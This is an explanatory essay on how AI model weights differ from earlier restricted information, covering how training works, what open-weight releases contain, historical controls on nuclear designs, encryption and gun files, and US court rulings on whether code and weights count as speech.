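# How AI model weights differ from earlier restricted information

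## What model weights are, and what earlier controls tried to restrict

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training and that determine what it does. The large language models behind chatbots have billions or trillions of them. Some companies keep their weights on their own machines and sell access to the model over a network, while others publish the weights for anyone to download.

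Governments and researchers disagree about whether the law should limit such publication, and they cite older cases involving bomb designs, encryption programs, gun files and virus genomes. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research institute RAND, observes that people already use such comparisons to justify proposals for governing AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and others want a halt to some research, like the one biologists agreed to in the 1970s. In December 2026, the US government was considering restrictions on American companies' use of Chinese models with published weights, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026).

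### From examples to a file of numbers

Two weights are enough to show how training works. Suppose a model predicts taxi fares from the length of the ride. It multiplies the distance, x, by one weight, w, and adds the other, b. Both weights start at zero, so the model predicts a fare of 0 for a 2 km ride. The real fare, y, was 5.

Training measures the error, commonly as the square of the gap, (wx + b − y)², which here is 25. It then calculates the gradient for each weight, which is how fast the error would change if that weight rose a little. For w the gradient is 2(wx + b − y)x, or −20, and for b it is 2(wx + b − y), or −10. Both are negative, so raising either weight slightly reduces the error. The training program subtracts a small multiple of each gradient, say 0.05 times the gradient, from its weight, which gives w = 1 and b = 0.5. The prediction for the same ride rises to 2.5, and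 the squared error falls from 25 to 6.25. A second ride, 1 km for a fare of 3, moves the weights to 1.15 and 0.65. After enough rides they settle at 2 and 1, which match the firm's tariff of 2 per kilometre plus a fixed charge of 1.

Those two numbers, saved in a file, are the weights. Their owner can delete every record of the rides and still predict the fare for a 10 km journey: 2 × 10 + 1 = 21. Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference, and it leaves the file unchanged. If the firm later raises its fixed charge, the owner can adjust the saved weights towards the new tariff by training on a handful of new rides, without starting again. Further training of an existing model, at a small fraction of the original cost, is called fine-tuning.

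A language model does the same with text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The error is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, wrote *microgpt*, which trains and runs a small model of this kind in 200 lines of code. According to Aktagon's *MicroGPT* (2026), the program trains on 32,000 names, one character at a time, and has 4,192 weights. In 1,000 steps its error falls from about 3.3, roughly what blind guessing among 27 characters would give, to 2.37. After that it can produce new names.

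Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, some 670 million times as many. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card that accompanies the download, reports that the model uses 104 billion of them for each token, because it routes each token through only 16 of its 896 specialised blocks. The file takes up 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight, as the programmer Simon Willison's figure from the day of release implies (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the multiplying.

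Models of this size are trained in stages. The fullest public account is probably *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The team's largest model has about 375 billion weights. It gained most of its knowledge in pre-training, which covered 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing and used most of the computation. The team then trained it on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Next, in post-training, copies of the model attempted tasks such as searching the web, a checking program scored the outcomes, and the training software adjusted the weights to favour what had worked. A final round of fine-tuning used 330 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of the pre-training total.

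### What surrounds the weights

People often use "the model" to mean any of several things, and a control on one may not restrict the others. In the taxi case, the architecture is the formula, distance times w plus b. The training code is the program that computes gradients and adjusts w and b, and the training data are the rides. An algorithmic insight is an idea about how to design or train models, in this case that one can find a tariff by reducing an error step by step.

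Someone with only the insight has no model, while someone with the weights and the architecture can predict fares without any ride data or knowledge of how training works. The architecture is necessary because 2.8 trillion numbers are useless to a person who doesn't know what calculations to do with them. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, made much the same distinction in its 2024 report on widely available model weights. The agency wrote that the weights encode what a model has learned, but that performance also depends on architecture, training procedure and data.

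Insights can be valuable on their own. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3's new architecture, along with better data and training recipes, gave it roughly 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor. A rival could read about such a change and apply it without downloading the weights.

### What an open-weight release includes and omits

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Developers differ in what else they release. Moonshot released Kimi K3 with a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). It described how it had collected the training datasets but did not release them. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that outsiders therefore cannot rebuild the model from scratch using the released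 material.

Open releases usually leave out the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that included it. *K2-Horizon*, which appeared in November, is an exception. Its team published 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 code repositories, the training logs and 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training) for a family of six models. The final weights of the largest model take up 758 gigabytes.

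Weights released to "anyone" can still come with conditions. Willison reports that a business that sells access to models and takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to use Kimi K3 commercially. Amazon's Ergo, a model of 1.1 trillion weights released in December 2026, has terms that restrict resale by companies with more than 20 million dollars in annual revenue. These clauses constrain firms with lawyers and a reputation, but they are unlikely to deter someone who means to commit a crime with the model.

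Downloaded weights also come without the protections that the developer runs on its own servers. With hosted access, people use a model over a network while the weights stay on the provider's machines, so the provider can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. When the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4, it warned that teams hosting the model themselves must build their own safeguards, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT. Refusals trained into the weights remain in the downloaded file, but NTIA notes that hostile users can remove them by fine-tuning and pass the altered model on. People also get around the safeguards of hosted models, with cleverly worded prompts or through fine-tuning services, so the difference is one of degree.

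Withdrawing weights is harder still, because a developer can take them off a website but can't delete the copies that people have already made. Mistral released an earlier model, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users download a file from each other's computers, so there is no central server to shut down.

### What earlier controls tried to restrict

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons secret by default, no matter who had come up with it. The restricted information included both ideas and engineering instructions. Building a bomb also required plutonium or highly enriched uranium, a plant to produce it and people who could machine it. Although dozens of states could acquire such weapons, Vermeer counts only ten that have built them.

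*Encryption software.* Encryption scrambles messages so that only the holder of a key can read them. Vermeer recounts how the United States classed encryption products as munitions and blocked exports of strong ones for about two decades. The restricted item was a program, though the National Security Agency also tried to restrict ideas when it warned an engineers' association that a symposium on cryptography would breach the arms-export rules. To benefit from the program, a spy or criminal needed a computer, a correspondent with compatible software and information to hide, because the program only kept that information secret.

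*Programs that break copy protection.* In 1999 a Norwegian teenager and his collaborators released DeCSS, a small program that unscrambled the contents of film DVDs. American law had banned the distribution of such tools the year before, and film studios sued the operators of websites that carried it. Besides the program, an infringer needed only a disc and a computer with a DVD drive.

*Gun design files.* In 2013, the Texas group Defense Distributed put the files for a mostly plastic pistol online. Within days, the State Department ordered the group to take them down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. The files are data that guide a 3D printer, so making the parts takes little skill. The owner still needed a printer, plastic, a nail to serve as the firing pin, and ammunition.

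*Software exploits.* An exploit is a program, or sometimes only a written description, for using a flaw in other software to get past its defences. In 2013 the states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms-export controls, added to their control lists tools for creating and delivering "intrusion software". To use an exploit, an attacker also needs a target that still runs the flawed software and some idea of what to do once inside. The exploit stops working against anyone who installs a fix for the flaw.

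*Pathogen sequences.* A genome sequence is a data file, a long string written in four letters, and the methods for altering a genome are laboratory instructions. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to withhold details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. It later dropped its objection to publishing revised versions. Making a pathogen from such details takes synthetic DNA, a laboratory and experienced people. In the 1970s biologists had restricted the experiments themselves. As Vermeer describes, they voluntarily stopped certain work on combining the DNA of different organisms until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced rules for resuming it.

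### The differences people claim

Those who think these precedents mislead when it comes to model weights rely on one or more of the following claims.

1. Weights are a working capability, whereas a design or a genome is knowledge that somebody still has to apply.
2. A model can supply practical skill that written instructions leave out, because its user can describe what went wrong and ask what to try next.
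3. Weights cost a great deal to create and almost nothing to copy.
4. Nobody can work out a trained model's weights by reasoning, as a physicist might work out the principle of a bomb.
5. Other developers need time to build a model with the same abilities, so withholding one set of weights delays everyone who lacks them.
6. People can use a model without possessing its weights, which gives a developer a choice other than publication or secrecy.
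7. A model may turn out to be dangerous only after its release, when users find abilities that its developer missed or add new ones.
8. Training and running the largest models takes scarce computing hardware, which governments can count and control.
9. The same weights serve almost every purpose at once, so a restriction aimed at one misuse also falls on medicine, teaching and ordinary office work.

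## When a difference between two cases defeats an analogy

No precedent matches a new case in every respect, so listing the differences between model weights and bomb designs is easier than saying which ones matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives examples from courts, which face the same problem. In 1932 Britain's House of Lords held a ginger-beer manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. It reasoned that the manufacturer owed care to people whom its product could foreseeably harm and who had no chance to examine it first. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse, although lifts and ginger beer have little in common. Judges did not apply it when a defective crane injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane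 and knew about its defects.

### The parts of an argument from precedent

An argument from precedent applies the lesson of a familiar case, which philosophers call the source, to a new one, the target. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set out such arguments in two columns, one for each case. The features both cases share are the positive analogy, and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the source that may or may not hold for the target. The terminology goes back to John Maynard Keynes.

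When encryption programs are the source of the analogy and model weights are the target, the positive analogy includes ease of copying and a mix of civilian and military uses. The negative analogy includes the resources needed to create them: a mathematician can devise a cipher with pen and paper, while a leading AI model requires a large computing cluster. The failure of controls on encryption belongs to the neutral analogy, since nobody yet knows whether controls on weights would also fail.

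Hesse required a causal connection between the features two cases share and the result inferred from them, so counting similarities and differences isn't enough to judge an analogy. "Has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments, but nobody would conclude that equal lines gather in groups because white swans do. Hesse also rejected an analogy once people discovered that the target lacked something essential to the source. Physicists had developed the theory of heat by comparing heat with a flowing fluid, and she thought the comparison became unacceptable when they found that the total amount of heat can change.

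Her rule about essential properties is too strict, because which properties are essential depends on the conclusion. Among rectangles with a given perimeter, the square encloses the largest area. This is a good reason to suspect that the cube encloses the largest volume among boxes with a given surface area, even though a box has a dimension that a rectangle lacks. The philosopher Paul Bartha instead proposes first explaining why the shared features led to the result in the source case, then checking whether the target case lacks anything that explanation relies on.

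Some differences strengthen an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes despite the cold, which is some reason to think microbes could have lived on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is now, so early Mars resembles the lakes less than present-day Mars does. But the case for life on early Mars is stronger, because cold is an obstacle to life.

A difference between model weights and an earlier case matters only if it changes one of the causes of the historical result. For example, the fact that bombs are made of metal and models are made of numbers is irrelevant unless someone shows that controls on bombs worked because inspectors could find the metal.

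Whether a difference defeats an analogy also depends on which result is in dispute. People who cite these precedents may be arguing about whether a restriction works, meaning that it keeps the item from the people it is aimed at for long enough to matter. They may be arguing about how much it burdens everyone else, or about whether it is lawful. A difference can affect the answer to one of these questions without affecting the others. The expense of training a model affects how soon a rival can build a substitute, but it gives a judge no reason to decide that publishing weights isn't speech. A model's wide usefulness makes a restriction more burdensome, but it doesn't make the file harder to copy.

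### "Encryption controls failed, so weight controls will fail"

Until the 1970s, according to Vermeer, the US government was practically the only user of encryption products. Then computer networks created commercial uses, and academics with funding from the National Science Foundation invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to get the foundation to stop paying for such research. Press reports that the agency was harassing scientists led to congressional hearings. The agency then began talking to academics in 1979, and they came to accept a limited security review of their work.

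That agreement did not last. Over the next two decades, officials refused to allow the export of products whose encryption was too strong or that did not reserve a decryption key for authorised requests. Meanwhile, banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on encryption. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. New legislation and free-speech lawsuits, including Bernstein's, weakened the government's power to enforce the export rules, which it had largely abandoned by 2000.

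Anyone who cites the history of encryption controls as an argument against controls on weights has to show that the encryption controls failed, why they failed, and that the same reasons apply to weights.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a study of export controls on AI, say that the controls on encryption failed. Vermeer thinks they very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users, who probably worried the security agencies most, still got it. The controls also did considerable harm. There is some evidence that American software firms lost market share to foreign competitors, and the weak "export-grade" option that engineers built into some standards left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. This record is discouraging for anyone who wants to keep a model from a foreign intelligence service, but less so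 for someone who only wants to keep it from casual criminals for a year or two.

Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the failure of the controls on encryption to academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry. Their explanation relies on several features of encryption. Copies of the software cost almost nothing, and people beyond the reach of American law could invent or write encryption themselves. Any ordinary computer could run the software, so officials had no scarce physical input to control. Businesses badly wanted encryption, and American law gave some protection to those who published it.

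Vermeer emphasizes politics more. He credits the early success of the controls to the consensus with academics and partly blames their collapse on the perceived exclusion of companies from later decisions. If he is right, easy copying was only part of the cause, and controls on model weights might last longer if AI developers supported them.

Weights share some of the features that made the encryption rules fail. They are easy to copy and businesses want them, though their legal position is less certain. The analogy is weakest on independent invention and physical inputs. A foreign programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published description, but nobody can write out the weights of Kimi K3 from Moonshot's technical report, so anyone who wants an equivalent without a copy has to train one. The hardware recommended for running the weights is also far beyond an ordinary computer.

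Restricting a technology may encourage rivals to build their own. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

These differences affect whether a control works, but they have little effect on the evidence about its economic cost. A restriction on weights could stay effective for longer than the encryption rules did and still hurt the restricting country's own companies.

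The encryption argument is also much stronger against an attempt to suppress a published model than against a rule that stops its publication, because once a developer has published the weights, anyone can download them and nobody needs to train a substitute. In January 2025, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the Biden administration placed the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) under export control for the first time, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect, so what could have been a direct test provides no evidence either way.

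### "Nuclear weapons spread slowly, so weights can be contained"

President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever built them, and one, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Supporters of restriction can reasonably call that a success. Again, whether restricting model weights would have a similar result depends on what kept the number low.

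Secrecy has done little to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Some American policymakers expected to keep their monopoly indefinitely, but Soviet spies penetrated the wartime bomb project, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Vermeer adds that determined research could always reach the same designs without espionage. Governments have therefore concentrated on things that inspectors can find, such as fissile material, test explosions and missiles.

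Someone who steals a bomb design must still obtain plutonium or uranium, but someone who steals model weights has skipped training, the expensive step, and needs only enough hardware to run the model. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that even researchers who compare chips with uranium acknowledge that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. By Bartha's test, this difference is a serious defect in the argument as applied to copies of a finished model, though it weakens the case for controlling who can train one less.

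Demand for warheads also differs from demand for model weights. Dozens of states could have overcome the scarcity of uranium but didn't build nuclear weapons, so treaties, alliances or a lack of interest must explain part of the weapons' slow spread. Nobody outside a government has a commercial use for a warhead, whereas companies everywhere want capable models. A policy to contain weights would have to restrain people who want them, which is harder than restraining most non-nuclear states has been. It would probably also block more civilian use, because governments could share nuclear power while trying to withhold weapons, but a weight file can't be divided into a civilian part and a military part.

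### Four technologies side by side

Vermeer avoids choosing a single precedent. He compares four technologies on characteristics that he considers important for governing them:

| Technology | Threatens safety or security | Has both civilian and military uses | Hard for newcomers to develop | Relies on physical things that governments can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
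| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe the 1970s, when biologists met at Asilomar. Vermeer cautions that the technology and its threats have changed since then.

The table has no column for AI because Vermeer expects the best approach to depend on how the technology develops. If AI poses serious risks, requires large resources to acquire and use, and relies on equipment that governments can monitor, he thinks nuclear institutions may offer a model. If the risks are minimal, governments could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but easy to develop, he suggests the norms biologists worked out among themselves may be a better guide than the encryption rules.

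Kimi K3 doesn't fit neatly into any of these scenarios. Few organisations could afford to build it, so it is close to nuclear technology in difficulty of development. But anyone may download it, so the difficulty of building such a model no longer stops people who only want to use one.

Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any mechanism that depends substantially on controlling the distribution of non-physical assets, such as model weights. He thinks such controls, including secrecy rules and intellectual property law, are often necessary but not sufficient.

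The category of "non-physical assets" combines two problems, copying and independent discovery, and nuclear secrets and encryption methods spread through both. Weights are just as exposed to copying, but a rival has to train a substitute, which takes money and hardware as well as knowledge. An unpublished weight file on a well-guarded server may therefore be easier to contain than nuclear secrets and encryption methods were. Vermeer also warns against setting national security against economic strength. That warning is harder to dismiss, because it depends on commercial demand, and demand for weights is high.

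### Concepts and warnings

An analogy that is a poor basis for prediction can still be a useful source of ideas. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, then followed up reference lists. She included works that focused on AI risk or governance and explicitly used the nuclear case, and excluded those that made no recommendations or engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory. The 43 works covered the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

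Hatz's central finding is that these authors often use the analogy for purposes that don't require the two technologies to be much alike. Some borrow concepts, as when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals could sabotage it. Others look for warnings. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. A plan for AI that locks in one country's lead would probably meet the same objection. Hatz also finds that the radical proposals of the 1940s make similarly ambitious ideas easier to discuss today.

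This is consistent with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of analogy, in which an analogy can justify taking an idea seriously without establishing how probable it is. But a warning that a policy won't work is also a prediction. To argue that an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could not police software, one needs to know what allows the original to police uranium. Hatz's selection rules may also favour the analogy somewhat, since a critic who dismissed it without studying a nuclear case would not be among the 43.

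Woodward and Rogoyski think that controls on open-weight models face the same problem as controls on encryption, since people can copy and share both at almost no cost. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, likewise doubts that any one country could contain such models by restricting access, because they are easy to copy and already spread across borders. Ease of copying supports that view for models that developers have already published, but for unpublished ones his argument also requires other developers to produce equivalents. He cites R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 despite American restrictions on chip exports, claiming that it rivalled leading proprietary models at a fraction of the cost. If such releases continue, independent development could defeat controls on weights much as it helped to defeat those on encryption. Gomes's remedy draws more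 on nuclear history. He wants chips that can verify what they are running, under an international body similar in role to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

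## Weights compared with ideas, instructions and program code

Those who reject the older precedents often start by distinguishing knowledge, such as a bomb design, from tools, such as a set of weights. This distinction is hard to apply to anything stored on a computer, because programmers study the same text that computers run. American judges have disagreed about where to draw the line since the 1990s, and their decisions now shape the dispute over whether the law may restrict publishing weights.

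### From an idea to a machine

The idea of Julius Caesar's cipher is to replace each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet. Written instructions would add what to do with X, Y and Z and how to reverse the process. A programmer can write the same procedure as source code, in a language such as Python, which people can read. A computer can translate that into compiled code, also called object code, which is a string of numbers that a processor carries out. A person can also apply the cipher by turning one of a pair of brass rings engraved with the alphabet against the other.

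An item's place on this scale depends partly on whether a person can learn from reading it and whether it works without anyone understanding it.

| Item | Can a person learn from it by reading? | Does it work without anyone understanding it? |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Yes | No |
| Written instructions | Yes | No, someone has to follow them |
| Source code | Yes, with training | Yes, once a computer has translated it |
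| Compiled code | With difficulty | Yes |
| Weights of a large model | Hardly at all | Yes, with software and hardware to run them |
| Machine | Only by taking it apart | Yes |

People can read source code and computers can run it, which is why courts have struggled with it. Weights resemble compiled code. Anyone with suitable software and enough chips can run Kimi K3, and neither the user nor Moonshot's engineers need to know how its 2.8 trillion numbers produce an answer.

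Weights are in one respect less readable than compiled code, because a single weight has no documented meaning. Each instruction in a compiled program has one, such as "add these two numbers", so a patient expert can trace what the program does. Most compiled programs were also first written as source code, whereas a trained model has no readable original. Its training code is readable, but it describes how to search for the weights and not what they will do.

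Much of the difficulty in reading weights comes from how many there are. Anyone can read the firm's tariff off the two weights of the taxi model, so the argument that nobody can learn from weights applies only to models with far more numbers than a person could follow.

### Weights among Bostrom's information hazards

The best-known classification of dangerous knowledge, in the philosopher Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), predates large language models. The paper defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It sorts these hazards partly by what is passed on. A data hazard involves specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard requires only a general idea, such as Bostrom's example of using nuclear fission to make a bomb,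 because a well-prepared developer can work out the rest.

Weights most resemble what Bostrom calls a data hazard, since their value lies in the exact numbers and a general description of a model won't run. But his definition covers only true information, and a weight of 0.37 is neither true nor false. Exploits raise the same problem, because a program for breaking into a computer isn't a true statement either. Bostrom also sets aside the harm that people do by giving commands, as when a dictator orders an invasion. A file of weights directs a computer's calculations, so it has something in common with such an order as well as with a blueprint.

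Releasing a model can also create an idea hazard. Bostrom points out that merely demonstrating that something is possible makes others more likely to attempt it. A company that announces a new ability shows that the ability is possible even if it keeps the weights private, so restricting weights would not remove this hazard.

Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effects, and he lists an "artificial intelligence hazard" among the risks from information technology systems, a different group from the risk that an enemy learns a secret. But this category is based on where the harm comes from, and it doesn't determine what someone hands over along with a weight file. In his scheme, weights take the form of data, though their effects are closer to those of a system.

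### Three appeals courts on program code

In 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, and Mozilla led a joint submission to NTIA, which was collecting comments for its report on open-weight models. The submission favoured openness and was signed by civil-society organisations and academics in law and computer science. It warned that US courts might find that export controls on publishing weights implicate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and it cited earlier rulings that source code is speech.

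Those rulings date from 1999 to 2001. A fourth appeals court, the Third Circuit, reviewed them in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) and found that they disagree more than the slogan "code is speech" suggests.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department refused to let him publish the source code or a paper about it, and he sued. The trial court decided that both were speech. It extended its reasoning to compiled code, which it thought still contained the text of the source program. On appeal, two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with Bernstein about the source code, because cryptographers used such code to state ideas precisely, test them and review each other's work. They expressed no opinion on compiled code, since they had no evidence about whether people used it to express anything.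 The third judge regarded encryption source code as a building tool.

On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion from earlier that year in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. They never did, because the government settled and allowed Bernstein to publish. The opinion therefore binds nobody, although judges and campaigners still cite it.

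Peter Junger, a professor who taught a course on computers and the law, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. In his case, the Sixth Circuit went further than the Ninth, holding in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges compared it with a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. They did not ask whether anyone was using a particular piece of code to exchange ideas. They accepted that a government could regulate what code does if the restriction passed intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to be substantially related to an important public interest. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met that standard.

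*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs, which the defendant had posted as both source code and compiled code. As the Third Circuit explains the decision, the Second Circuit distinguished between code addressed to a computer, a user and another programmer. On this reading, commands to a computer are never protected speech. A program's communication with its user may be protected, depending on whether it conveys something to the user's mind. The court presumed that code passed between programmers was protected, even when compiled, because it could convey information to a knowledgeable person. It still upheld the ban on distributing DeCSS because the ban targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, not the information it conveyed.

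None of these decisions stopped a government from restricting a program that worked as a tool. Bernstein got what he wanted through a settlement, Junger won the right to have his objections tested, and Corley lost his case.

### Rozenshtein's argument about weights

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, responded to the joint submission. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reasons roughly as follows:

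1. Code counts as speech only when people use it much as they use writing or mathematical notation, and when that use outweighs its function as a tool.
2. People don't generally use weights to express ideas to each other. They use them to make a computer perform inference.
3. Weights are also in a form that even skilled engineers can't read, so they are unsuitable for communication between people.
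4. Courts therefore have no reason to presume that the First Amendment protects the distribution of weights, as opposed to the research papers and readable source code behind them.

His first premise conflicts with the Sixth Circuit's decision in Junger's case, so he turns to a criticism of that decision by the law professor Orin Kerr. If you invented a padlock, you could describe it to a friend, but your friend would learn more by taking one apart. By the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, the padlock would then be a means of exchanging ideas about padlocks, and the First Amendment would protect it. The same reasoning would protect robbing a bank, because doing so teaches people about bank robbery. Kerr argues that every object and act conveys information about itself, so if that were enough to make something speech, the law could not treat anything as conduct.

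The padlock example is useful here because researchers do learn from weights. The K2-Horizon team's checkpoints, for example, let others study how a model changes during training. A researcher can download the checkpoints, run or alter them, and measure what happens, just as the friend can take the padlock apart. Kerr's argument implies that this kind of learning doesn't turn the file into speech.

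Rozenshtein anticipates the objection that the raw output of a DNA sequencer is as dull to read as a list of weights, yet scientists publish it and the First Amendment may protect it. He replies that people use weights mainly to get a computer to do something, and only rarely as a description of the world. That seems right about most downloads, but it makes a file's legal status depend on what most of its users do with it.

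Rozenshtein also allows two exceptions. First, publishing weights mainly to protest AI regulation would convey a message. The government could still restrict it by showing an important interest unrelated to suppressing that message and a restriction no broader than necessary. Second, a restriction on weights might violate the rights of people who want to use a model, just as a government can't ban a video game merely because nobody reads its compiled code. He thinks hosted access largely answers this concern, because most people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude never need the weights.

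Whether a user who is refused a model's weights can still use the hosted model depends on what else the government restricts. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of how to restrict dangerous AI, consider a licensing system that would cover network access as well as the release of weights. Under such a system, the user might be refused both. The provider of a hosted model may also refuse requests for lawful speech, and someone running the weights at home could avoid those refusals.

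### The gun-file ruling and the case for protection

In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to send unlicensed residents digital files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed, the group that had published the design files for the plastic pistol, claimed that all computer code is protected speech. The Third Circuit rejected that claim in February 2026, holding that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Anyone who invokes the amendment's protection has to show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas.

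To decide, a court has to consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what, if anything, it communicates. The judges used Kerr's example of a bank robbery. They also cited earlier rulings about aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as technical tools, like a compass, even though they convey information.

The Third Circuit's ruling supports Rozenshtein's conclusion but doesn't adopt his test. His test requires the expressive use of code to outweigh its function, whereas the court excluded purely functional code, which leaves room for code with mixed purposes. A company that publishes weights with a technical report and invites scientists to examine them could probably point to some expressive purpose. Its lawyers would then have a case for First Amendment coverage. Coverage would require a judge to examine the restriction, but the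 restriction could still be upheld, as the DVD law was. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protection.

The Supreme Court may overturn the ruling. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked it to decide whether the First Amendment covers all communicative code or only code that shows further signs of expressiveness. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) listed no decision at the start of December.

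Rozenshtein overstates his third premise, that courts have wisely avoided treating the transmission of compiled code as protected expression. According to the Third Circuit, the judges in the DVD case presumed that sending such code from one programmer to another was protected expression. A lawyer defending the publication of weights could rely on that reading, but would still have to show that weights convey something a person can understand.

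Mark and Scher agree with him about weights. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, since engineers write them in readable languages, discuss them and learn them in university courses. Nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. They compare the distinction to one in a skyscraper's plans, where the architect's design expresses something but the lift shafts and foundations only have to work. They slightly misstate Bernstein's case by saying the Ninth Circuit rejected the idea that compiled code is speech, a question the court left open.

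They also give the best reason for doubting the comparison with a skyscraper, which is that a language model, unlike a lift shaft, produces language. They expect courts to protect text that people write with a model as an amplified form of the user's own speech. If courts do, restricting weights means restricting equipment for producing speech, which is harder to justify than restricting equipment for unlocking DVDs.

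Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, considers the developer's side. In *303 Creative*, the Supreme Court classed a designer's wedding websites as pure speech because they would contain original words and images celebrating a couple, despite the argument that they were a commercial product. Anthropic's employees write a "constitution" of values and train the Claude models on it. By analogy, a model trained this way may convey its makers' message. This argument might help a company resist an order to change those values, but it offers less support for publishing weights, since users of a hosted model get the same message.

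Rozenshtein, like Mark and Scher, argues from cases about other software, not from a decision about weights. Mark and Scher add that the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech. A recent decision about AI developers concerned mandatory disclosure, not a ban on publishing models. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, a court held that California could probably require developers to publish details of their training data, because this compelled speech only in a commercial context.

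If Mark and Scher are right about the legal difference between algorithms and weights, the government would find it easier to stop a company from releasing a model than to stop a researcher from explaining how to build one. Classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, and the government would have to prove that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Even if courts treated weights as speech, a licensing system for model releases could survive, provided it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government justified each refusal. Mark and Scher favour both kinds of restriction, so their doubts about classifying research deserve particular attention.

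### Printed weights, ciphers and gun files

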